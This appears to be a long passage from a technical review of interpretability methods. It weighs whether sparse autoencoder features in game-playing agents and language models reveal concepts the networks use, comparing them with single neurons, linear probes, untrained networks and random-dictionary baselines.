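Even if the shape and bucket features were perfect, no weighted sum of them could tell which rule a move fits. Suppose each of the eight features had a weight, and the two weights for a move summed to a positive number whenever the move fitted R1 and a negative number whenever it fitted R2. The four R1 moves together use each shape and each bucket once, and so do the four R2 moves. Both sets of sums therefore add up to the total of all eight weights, which would have to be both positive and negative.

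Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules are closely related, that the evidence from played episodes is qualitative, and that grouping features can hide redundancy. They limit their strongest conclusion, that the features recover task concepts and concrete actions that depend on the rule, to this two-rule setting. That claim is fair, because the sparse code changes after a rejection, in step with the agent's change of strategy. But the agent could have changed strategy without first identifying the rule and using it to choose the bucket.

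### Conjunctions can come from the autoencoder

The agent might represent the rule separately even though the dictionary contains only conjunctions. Suppose the rule and the chosen shape have directions at right angles, and a decision combines them at strength 1 each. A dictionary with one feature for the rule and one for the shape reconstructs the activation with a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can do the same with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), so its L1 penalty is lower. Eight such features cover every combination of rule and shape, and this dictionary has room for thousands. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the general tendency for a feature like "red triangle" to replace separate features for "red" and "triangle".

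The blog post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* tried this on artificial data in which every example combined one of two "colours" with one of two "shapes". The autoencoders mostly learned the pairs. A commenter objected that in the first dataset the colour and shape in each pair always appeared together at equal strength, so the pairs were the real structure of the data, and the post's author agreed. The game has the same problem. Once the agent knows the rule, every decision involves both a rule and a shape, and recorded activations alone may not show whether the network represents them together or separately.

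An autoencoder could also have a feature for the rule that fails to fire in some cases where the rule applies. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows that when one feature occurs only alongside a more general one, an autoencoder can add the general feature's direction to the specific feature, so the general feature doesn't fire when the specific one does. In the game, an R1 feature might fire for circles, stars and triangles but not for squares, because the "square to bucket 2" feature already includes the R1 direction.

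Autoencoders can, however, find rule-like features in larger models. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemma 1 2B prompts that demonstrated a task with examples such as "hot → cold, big → small". They found features that were active for a given task across many different words. About 90 per cent of these features' activation was at the arrows, just before the model has to answer. Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples made the model better at the corresponding task, and most features had little effect on unrelated tasks.

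A small network trained from scratch may not develop anything similar. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer hidden functions from examples. They could often extract an activation that transferred the function to a new prompt, but it tended to be weak and mixed with information about the particular input. With one example format, they found no sign of it.

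### Looking for the rule across shapes

A feature for R1 should fire whenever the agent's history supports R1, whichever shape the agent is about to move, and should not fire when the history supports R2. This is easy to check by scoring each feature against the rule separately for circles, stars, squares and triangles. A conjunction feature, which fires for R1 combined with one particular shape, would pass only for that shape.

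Because the autoencoder may have merged the rule with the shapes, a linear probe on the original activations should accompany this check. Scoring the probe on the same shapes that it trained on would not be enough, since it could add up four conjunctions and call the result R1. It should train on some shapes and face others in the test. The two mappings happen to make this very informative. Suppose the probe trains on circles and triangles, then has to identify the rule from decisions about stars and squares:

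| What the activations encode | Expected accuracy on stars and squares |
|---|---|
| The rule, separately from the shape | Near 100% |
| A separate state for each pair | About 50% |
| Only the chosen bucket | Near 0% |

Circles and triangles go to buckets 0 and 3 under R1 and to buckets 1 and 2 under R2, so a probe that relies on the bucket will learn to associate 0 and 3 with R1. The buckets are reversed for stars and squares, so the probe gets all of those cases wrong.

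Neuroscientists have used the same design. Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, recorded neurons in mice that chose between two levers, one with a 70 per cent chance of reward and the other with 10 per cent. The levers swapped roles from time to time without any signal. Some neurons fired on only one type of trial, such as a press of the right lever while it was the better one. Others distinguished the two reward arrangements whichever lever the mouse pressed. A decoder trained on one type of trial from each arrangement identified the arrangement on the remaining types well above chance, which it could not have done by learning only which lever the mouse pressed.

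Whether a search finds a rule feature in the game could depend on which token and layer it examines. The first marker token is a promising place to look, because the agent has not yet selected a piece there and doesn't need the rule to select one. A rule signal at that token would be hard to explain as information about the bucket alone.

Earlier layers may also be better places to look for a rule feature than later ones. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained six-layer transformers to predict sequences from hidden sources. In one version, each source was a table of probabilities for the next token given the current one, so the right prediction depended on both the source and the token, much as the right bucket depends on both the rule and the shape. They divided the variation in activations explained by source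 and token into parts due to the source alone, the token alone and particular combinations of the two. The combinations accounted for less than 2 per cent of this variation in each of the first three layers but for 42 and 51 per cent in the last two. If the game-playing agent works similarly, an autoencoder trained on activations near the output could find only features for combinations of rule and shape, even though the network represents the rule on its own a few layers earlier.

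### When the agent is wrong about the rule

An agent can explicitly hold a mistaken concept, as it may on its opening moves. Tan and colleagues describe two openings, triangle to bucket 2 and circle to bucket 1. Both fit R2, so the agent seems to assume R2 by default. When the true rule is R1, a feature for the agent's hypothesis should indicate R2 on the opening move and change after the rejection. Scored against the true rule, this feature would look no better than chance on opening moves, so researchers would need to label each decision with the rule the agent appears to be following.

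An opening guess is fairly weak evidence because the agent could have a fixed response to an empty history. Editing the history would be a stronger test. In an episode under R2, the experimenter could insert a record of bucket 3 accepting a triangle, so that the agent's evidence favours R1. If the agent has a rule state, that state should switch to R1 for every shape, and the agent should then make moves such as square to bucket 2, which the game will reject.

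Changing the rule during an episode would also separate the agent's hypothesis from the true rule. The game's rule language allows one rule to replace another after a set number of successful moves, so R2 could replace R1 after four. On its next move, the agent would have four successes supporting R1, which no longer holds, and the feature should still indicate R1. Results after the game rejects that move would be harder to interpret, because the rule never changed within an episode during training.

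### Changing the rule state

These tests could find a state that tracks the agent's hypothesis even if the agent doesn't use it. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar case in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Typically three to five of its several hundred sparse features correlated strongly with task variables, but setting them to zero barely reduced accuracy.

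An intervention can test for use. Suppose a triangle has just gone into bucket 3 successfully, so the rule is R1, and the next square belongs in bucket 2. Before the agent chooses the bucket, the experimenter changes the candidate rule state to its R2 value. If later layers treat that state as the rule, the square should go to bucket 0. But two other kinds of feature could send the square there as well, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with other shapes:

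| Intervention | Square | Star | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Set the rule state to R2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Switch on "square to bucket 0" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch on "bucket 0" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only a rule state should make the agent send each shape to its R2 bucket. Switching on a pair feature for the wrong shape may disturb the agent's choice, but it should not specifically lead the agent to send a star to bucket 3.

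Yan and colleagues intervened similarly on their transformers. They replaced the part of the activations representing the source with one representing a chosen mixture of sources, then compared the output with the correct prediction for that mixture. For the probability tables, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the directions to the wrong sources, it stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. The effect therefore depended on the specific content of the state, not just on changing it.

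If the square still goes to bucket 2 after the intervention, the agent may have no rule state, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong one. Later layers may also have reread the accepted triangle from the history and restored R1. To rule this out, the experimenter could hold the state at its R2 value through the later layers, or block them from attending to the earlier moves.

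## Do sparse features show more than single neurons or linear probes?

Tan and colleagues scored their features against labelled concepts, but they did not score the agent's own units or a linear probe on the same labels. Without those comparisons, it is hard to say what the autoencoder contributed. A single unit may already fire whenever the concept applies, in which case the autoencoder isn't needed to find it. Or a probe may detect the concept where no feature does, meaning the autoencoder missed something in the activations. Researchers made both comparisons in a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and the autoencoder did slightly worse.

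### Channels and features in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on ten-by-ten levels with four boxes and four targets. After two billion steps, it solved 99.3 per cent of ordinary test levels and 76.6 per cent of a harder set.

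The agent's network is recurrent, so it carries its internal state from one step to the next. It is also convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every square. It has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer outputs 32 numbers per square, one for each channel, so a researcher can draw any channel as a ten-by-ten map of the level.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate TopK autoencoders for each layer on the 32-number vectors from individual squares. They tried dictionaries of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 features, with between 4 and 16 active at a time. They selected autoencoders that explained more than 90 per cent of the variance and whose features looked interpretable on inspection. The features they report come from the last layer, with eight active per square. The scores below are F1, in per cent:

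| Concept | Single channel | SAE feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 | – |
| Unsolved box or target | 92.8 | 90.7 | – |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 | – |
| Agent moves down next | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Agent moves left next | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Agent moves right next | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

Across all four moves, including up, the features scored 5.9 points lower than the channels on average. Every interpretable feature that Taufeeque and colleagues identified had a corresponding channel that was about as clean or cleaner. The probes could combine all the channels, yet they gained only three points over single channels on "down" and almost nothing on "left" and "right". These concepts are therefore represented mostly by single channels.

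The features did worse mainly on recall. The "left" feature had higher precision than the channel, at 96.1 per cent compared with 85.5 per cent, but it missed 37 per cent of the left moves, while the channel missed 15 per cent. The TopK rule may explain the misses, since it sets a feature to zero at any square where eight others are stronger. The dictionary may also have divided "left" among several features.

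If a single channel signals a concept, that concept is explicit by Kirsh's standard without any autoencoder, because the next layer can read it with one weight. This doesn't establish whether later computation reads it, or whether the agent acts on the channel's signal when that signal is wrong.

The comparison also covers fairly easy concepts. Three are visible in the image, and the others describe the agent's next move, which the last layer must pass to the output. Taufeeque and colleagues picked the features by eye, so they may have missed one whose meaning is hard to see on a map. Their list has no feature for where each box will go later in the level, although a probe trained on labelled examples recovered this with an F1 of 86.4 when it used all three layers.

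A large transformer might give a different result. The Sokoban network stores facts about a square at that square, so its channels don't have to encode position. There is also little to record about each square, so thirty-two channels may be enough without superposition. The network's recurrent layers apply non-linear functions to each channel separately, which favours concepts that line up with channels. In a transformer, the vector that passes from layer to layer has to hold all the information that later layers use about a token and its context. Those layers read the vector through weighted sums, so concepts have no particular reason to line up with its individual coordinates.

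Convolution alone does not guarantee that individual neurons are easy to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations of AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, than its neurons did.

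### Neurons in language models

The usual argument for autoencoders comes from language models. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron, although the most natural unit of computation in a network, usually responds to too many unrelated things to be a good unit for human understanding. In late 2026, several researchers re-examined neurons and found them much easier to interpret than that argument implies.

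Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In the Sokoban network, too, a single channel marks unsolved boxes and targets with positive values and solved ones with negative values, so it can be counted as one mixed unit or as two poles with one job each.

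Cammarata argues that most of the apparent mixing comes from generalisation. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the 90 per cent figure as a rough guide, since it depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing.

The share of neurons that people can interpret depends heavily on their criteria and tools. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 from the same network. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning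 neuron too loosely. A loose enough description can fit almost any set of examples.

Prediction is a better test, because a description broad enough to fit any text can't be used to predict when a neuron will fire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of neurons. The model could tell passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test.

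Sparsity used to be another reason to prefer autoencoders, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation of one prediction may therefore be very long, even if a person can interpret each neuron.

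What a neuron contributes to later computation matters more for explicitness than what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which is part of the name of the program John the Ripper and also the name of the fourth Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

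A label based on the inputs would be misleading here, because the neuron gives later layers only the information that "John" is a likely answer, not that the subject is password cracking. Similarly, in a policy, a unit that fires when an object is between a robot's fingers may do nothing more specific than slow the robot down.

### Describing a unit with a logical formula

An autoencoder replaces a network's units with new ones that are meant to have simple labels. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) instead keep the original units and allow complicated labels. They studied agents trained on the card game Blackjack and on Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft, and examined a layer of 64 units in each.

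The method starts from a list of simple concepts that are true or false in any state of the game, such as "the player's cards total 17". For each unit, it searches for the formula that best matches the states in which the unit is active, combining up to five concepts with "and", "or" and "not". It measures the match by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the formula is true and the unit is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. A similarity *J* corresponds to an F1 of 2*J*/(1 + *J*).

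One Blackjack unit matched "the player's total is between 17 and 21" with a similarity of 0.92, or an F1 of about 0.96. One Lunar Lander unit was active when either leg touched the ground. Other formulas are harder to put into words. For example, the formula for unit 5 in Lunar Lander combines conditions on position, tilt and sideways speed, and a pilot would have no name for that combination.

Blackjack has 33 simple concepts, and joining five of them with "or" already gives the search 237,336 formulas to choose from. A close match may therefore show only that a unit is active in some set of game states and that the formula roughly describes that set. Later layers do receive the unit's activation as a single number, so the unit may well represent something explicitly, but it need not be a category that a person would recognise.

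Jiang and colleagues checked their labels by changing the state of the game. When the agent had a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, the Blackjack unit had an activation of 2.04 and the agent took no more cards. When they changed the total to 14, the unit switched off and the agent took another card. They conclude that the labels capture the network's decision-making logic.

The check supports a weaker conclusion, because changing the player's total changes everything the network computes from it, and any competent player takes a card on 14 against a 9. To test the unit itself, an experimenter would leave the total at 20 and switch off only the unit. In the published weights, the unit adds 0.371 times its activation to the score for sticking and 0.157 times its activation to the score for taking a card, so at an activation of 2.04 it raises the score for sticking by about 0.44 more. Switching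 it off would change the decision only if the score for sticking, with the unit on, were ahead by less than that.

### When a probe beats every feature

If labels exist, a linear probe usually does better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? (2025)* tested whether adding classifiers trained on SAE codes improves on a good set of ordinary classifiers. It deliberately used difficult conditions, where a dictionary of meaningful features might help most. The advantages reported in earlier work disappeared against these stronger baselines. SAE features also performed poorly when the data shifted, so a feature may not track its concept in new situations.

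The paper notes that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a classifier only a slight advantage, so poor classification does not prove that the features are wrong. It also cites a contrary result from 2025, in which modified SAE classifiers outperformed ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. However, those classifiers used several tokens at a time, while the probes used only one.

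Newer comparisons outside language give similar results. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examines a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. For "strand", one of the shapes a stretch of protein can take, a probe had an F1 of 0.82 and the best single feature had 0.51. A probe that used all the features recovered about 97 per cent of the original probe's F1 in the main part of the model. The autoencoder had kept the information but spread it over many features.

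In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted how badly the model would misjudge a neutrino's direction, with an AUROC of 0.925 (the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5). No single feature passed the study's tests for the same task. The probe's success does not show that it found a concept the model holds. The model may represent its own likely error across many features, but the probe could also be adding up separate properties that make an event hard to reconstruct, a sum the model never computes.

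Intervention can help to separate these cases. In the Boltz-1 study, moving activations along the probe's direction for "coil", another protein shape, changed how much coil the model predicted, so the probe had found something the model responds to. The best single coil feature had no such effect. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a probe for which box the agent will push next. It had an F1 of 74.2, but when they edited the activations to change the probe's answer, the agent's action changed to match in only 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 49.3 per cent for the probe that predicts where boxes will go.

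A probe may thus be able to decode which box the agent will push next even if the agent does not use that variable. The low figure is not conclusive, because Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time and the rest of the grid still held contradictory information. But a good probe score alone would not have shown whether the agent uses the variable.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

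Autoencoders need no labels, so the best argument for them is that they can find concepts nobody has labelled. The Boltz-1 study cites companion work in which automated labelling of the model's SAE features found a functional pattern in kinases, a family of enzymes, that was missing from the standard protein annotations.

Game-playing agents are a promising place to look for unfamiliar concepts because some of them play better than any person. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) looked for concepts that distinguish good plans from bad ones in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves. Poupart therefore trained the autoencoder on pairs of activations, one from a position along the best line of play and the other from a position along a worse line. Each was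 joined to the activation for the position where the two lines began.

The dictionary has a common part **c** and a differentiating part **d**. With + for the better line and − for the worse one, the training loss includes the extra term

‖**c**⁺ − **c**⁻‖₁ + ‖**d**⁺ ⊙ **d**⁻‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and ⊙ multiplies two codes feature by feature. The first part is zero when the common features are the same for both lines, and the second is zero when no differentiating feature fires for both. Another loss term is lower when a linear classifier can use the differentiating features to separate the better line from the worse one.

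Poupart then tested the features on new positions. A classifier using the differentiating features had an F1 of only 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the common features and 0.578 for both together. (Poupart writes that the common features did better, which contradicts the article's own figures.) If the two kinds of line are equally frequent, as the pairing implies, random guessing would score about 0.5. So the features designed to separate good plans from bad ones barely did. Some of the common features fired only on particular lines of play, and Poupart compares them to look-up tables.

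There is less evidence for the names of the features. Poupart hand-picked a few features and inspected the positions that activated them most, which suggested "protection" for one and "rook threat" for another. Poupart did not test whether changing either feature would change the program's play. Tan and colleagues' later autoencoder at least links its features to the agent's own action scores.

A feature's suggestive name still gives researchers a concept to test. If a feature seems to mean "rook threat", they can write a short program to mark every position in which a rook threatens a piece, then score the feature, each unit and a linear probe on those labels. If one unit does as well as the feature, the autoencoder has helped locate a concept that was already explicit in the network. If the feature matches the probe and no unit comes close, the autoencoder has found, without labels, a direction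 that a search through units would have missed. Taufeeque and colleagues found no feature of this second kind in their Sokoban network.

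## How selective would features look if the agent had learned nothing?

If a researcher scores thousands of features against a concept, one will score highest even if none is related to the concept. A high score is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher repeats the search on something that has learned nothing, such as features that fire at random or an untrained network.

### Matches by chance

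Tan and colleagues scored their features on 10,000 activations, and their dictionary has at least 8,721 features. Suppose a concept is true for 2,500 of those activations, and every feature fires exactly once, at random. About 2,180 features will then fire when the concept is true. Each of these has a measured precision of 100 per cent and passes a threshold of 80 per cent, while the other features fail it. The surviving group misses a given occurrence of the concept only if all 8,721 features fire somewhere else. The probability of that is (1 − 0.0001)⁸⁷²¹, or about 0.42, so the group covers about 58 per cent of the concept's occurrences. With 16,384 features, it would cover 81 per cent.

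Features that fire more often are less likely to pass by luck. A feature that fires five times has to be right at least four times, which has a probability of 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵, or about 0.016. For a dictionary of 8,721 features, the expected results are:

| Firings per feature | Chance that a feature passes | Features that pass | Share of occurrences covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2,180 | 58% |
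| 5 | 1.6% | 136 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 4 | 1% |
| 50 | Below 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 | 0% |

The calculation assumes that the researcher chooses the features and scores them on the same samples. If the researcher instead scores the 2,180 features chosen in the first row on 10,000 new samples, where each again fires once at random, the group fires on about 20 per cent of the samples, whether the concept is true or false. Its precision falls to 25 per cent, the share of all samples in which the concept is true.

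Requiring a minimum firing count also works, even without new data. If every feature fires 20 times, the expected number that pass by luck is about 0.003. But a minimum count also excludes features for rare events, such as a slipped grasp, unless the researcher records enough of those events.

Tan and colleagues don't describe a separate set of samples for choosing features or a minimum firing count, so their recall figures alone can't rule out a contribution from chance. That doesn't make their result spurious. Their bucket groups, for instance, had a precision of only 0.513, whereas a group of features that each fired once would never be wrong on the samples used to choose it. Real features fire at many different rates, so we can't tell from the table how much luck contributed to any one score.

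Shuffling the labels gives a better estimate. The researcher keeps the recorded firings, randomly reassigns the labels among the samples, and reruns the entire search, repeating both steps many times. In the one-firing example, the shuffled labels would also produce a coverage of about 58 per cent, so the original score would not be evidence of selectivity.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes those correlations,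 but it would not remove an effect that is far above chance, even if the effect is just as large in an untrained network.

### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) tested this in the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the ordinary models and on several versions that had learned little or nothing. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the learned vectors for the input tokens. Another version used the weights from before training. As a control, they also kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random noise for each token.

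For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and then used them to predict which tokens each feature fired on. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did worse relative to the trained ones. A feature with a clear, predictive description can therefore come from a network that has learned nothing.

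Heap and colleagues don't establish why this happens, but one possibility they raise is that an untrained network still passes on the structure of its input. Suppose the input is **x** = *D***z** + **ε**, where **z** lists which things are present, the columns of *D* give the pattern that each thing adds to the input, and **ε** is noise. A layer of random weights *W* turns this into

*W***x** = (*WD*)**z** + *W***ε**

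The list **z** is unchanged, and each thing still has a fixed pattern, which is now a column of *WD*. If few things are present at a time, an autoencoder can recover them from the output much as it could from the input. In a game, a ghost at a certain place adds roughly the same pattern to the pixels each time, so it also adds roughly the same pattern to a random layer's output. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with non-linear units also seemed to preserve this kind of structure. The networks possibly amplified it too, which is the other explanation they consider.

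The trained models still differed from the random ones. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few. They explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one. Their result undermines the use of average description scores as evidence of learned computation.

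The difference between trained and random networks may be larger for agents than for language models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. They suggest that words already divide language into sparse, meaningful pieces, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear sparsely in the record of a game.

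For agents, whether an untrained network has a selective feature probably depends more on the concept than on the type of network. The Ms. Pacman feature for losing the last life coincides with a distinctive animation, so an untrained copy of the network could well have a similar feature. An untrained network is much less likely to have a feature for a hidden rule, because identifying the rule requires comparing earlier moves with their outcomes.

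### Random dictionaries

An autoencoder's features can also look good because its dictionary is large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They used a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

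- In one version, the decoder directions stayed at random values, and only the encoder and constants could learn.
- In another, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.)
- In the last, the encoder weights stayed random, so training could adjust only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

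The table gives average scores over three runs for the BatchTopK design. Single-feature probing measures how accurately the best feature classifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
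|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders. Their comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across the models and layers they tried, individual baselines scored significantly below the trained autoencoder in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. The baseline that did best on editing is also far from random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6, whose direction can be set by training.

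The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for selectivity because the encoder determines when a feature fires. The random encoder's best features had about three-fifths of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Testing on new samples would not remove this effect, because with so many random directions, some will lie closer than usual to the direction of a given concept, and those features carry information about it.

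Small networks are more prone to this problem. If we draw 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. With 8,721 random directions in 256 dimensions, as in the rule-learning agent, the closest has a cosine similarity of about 0.24.

All four autoencoders in the table read activations from the same trained network, so even if a random dictionary scores well, the concept may be present in those activations and the network may use it. But such a score undermines the inference that the autoencoder has found the network's own components. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

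They also tested recovery directly, with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs they tried explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so a search for a rare event in an agent's episodes could fail even if the reconstruction is good.

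### Noise in the tests themselves

Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one unchanged autoencoder five times with different random seeds on SAEBench, the suite that supplied the probing test above. Two single scores on that test have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the gap between the trained autoencoder and the random decoder was 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs, but their result is better evidence that the test could not separate the two autoencoders than that they were equally good.

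A newer probing test with 113 datasets instead of five was much more precise, with a threshold of 0.004. Two other tests in the suite measure how cleanly deleting features removes a concept. At some settings, their scores fell as the autoencoder trained, so an untrained dictionary would score higher than a trained one. Chanin also compared four similar autoencoders and found that only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence. Researchers who study agents usually have far fewer than 113 tasks, so small differences between their autoencoders deserve similar caution.

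### Retraining the autoencoder

Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts learn many different features, though one might expect them to find the same ones if the features belonged to the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted two features as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions matched with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. When nine autoencoders were trained for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had very accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

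Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

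An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, but each run divided that region differently. For example, if a robot policy represents the gripper's position on a table in two dimensions, one autoencoder might divide it into left, right, near and far, and another might use diagonal directions. Few of their features would match, although both autoencoders would represent the same position.

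Stability also distinguished trained from untrained networks, which description scores had failed to do. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had accurate descriptions. Studies of agents still need the untrained control, however. In simulations by Gerasimov and colleagues, clearly separate input features reappeared in almost every run, so a game with a few distinct objects might produce stable features even in an untrained network.

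The amount of training data also affects stability. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counted features from different seeds as matching if their cosine similarity was above 0.9. About 20 per cent matched after training on 200 million activations, but at most 0.34 per cent matched when the autoencoders trained repeatedly on only 12,288 distinct activations. A few hundred robot episodes may be closer to the smaller sample than the number of time steps suggests, because neighbouring steps are so similar. Small dictionaries can still be stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature autoencoder with five seeds and matched 93.3 per cent of its features, at the looser threshold of 0.7.

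Two matching directions may still affect the network differently because their encoders can fire at different times. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends removing each feature of a matched pair and checking that both removals change the network's output in the same way.

### New examples of the same situation

A feature can fire on a coherent set of examples and still fail to fire on similar ones. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on new examples similar to those that activate it. This resembles recall but needs no label for the concept. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature.

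Of 1,347 features with good descriptions in a dictionary of about a million, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The 82 are only about 6 per cent of those tested, but the method had already excluded most of the dictionary's features, such as those that fired too rarely. Poor new passages do not fully explain the failures, because people judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent for real activating passages. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, so enlarging a dictionary to find more specific features can make features less dependable on average.

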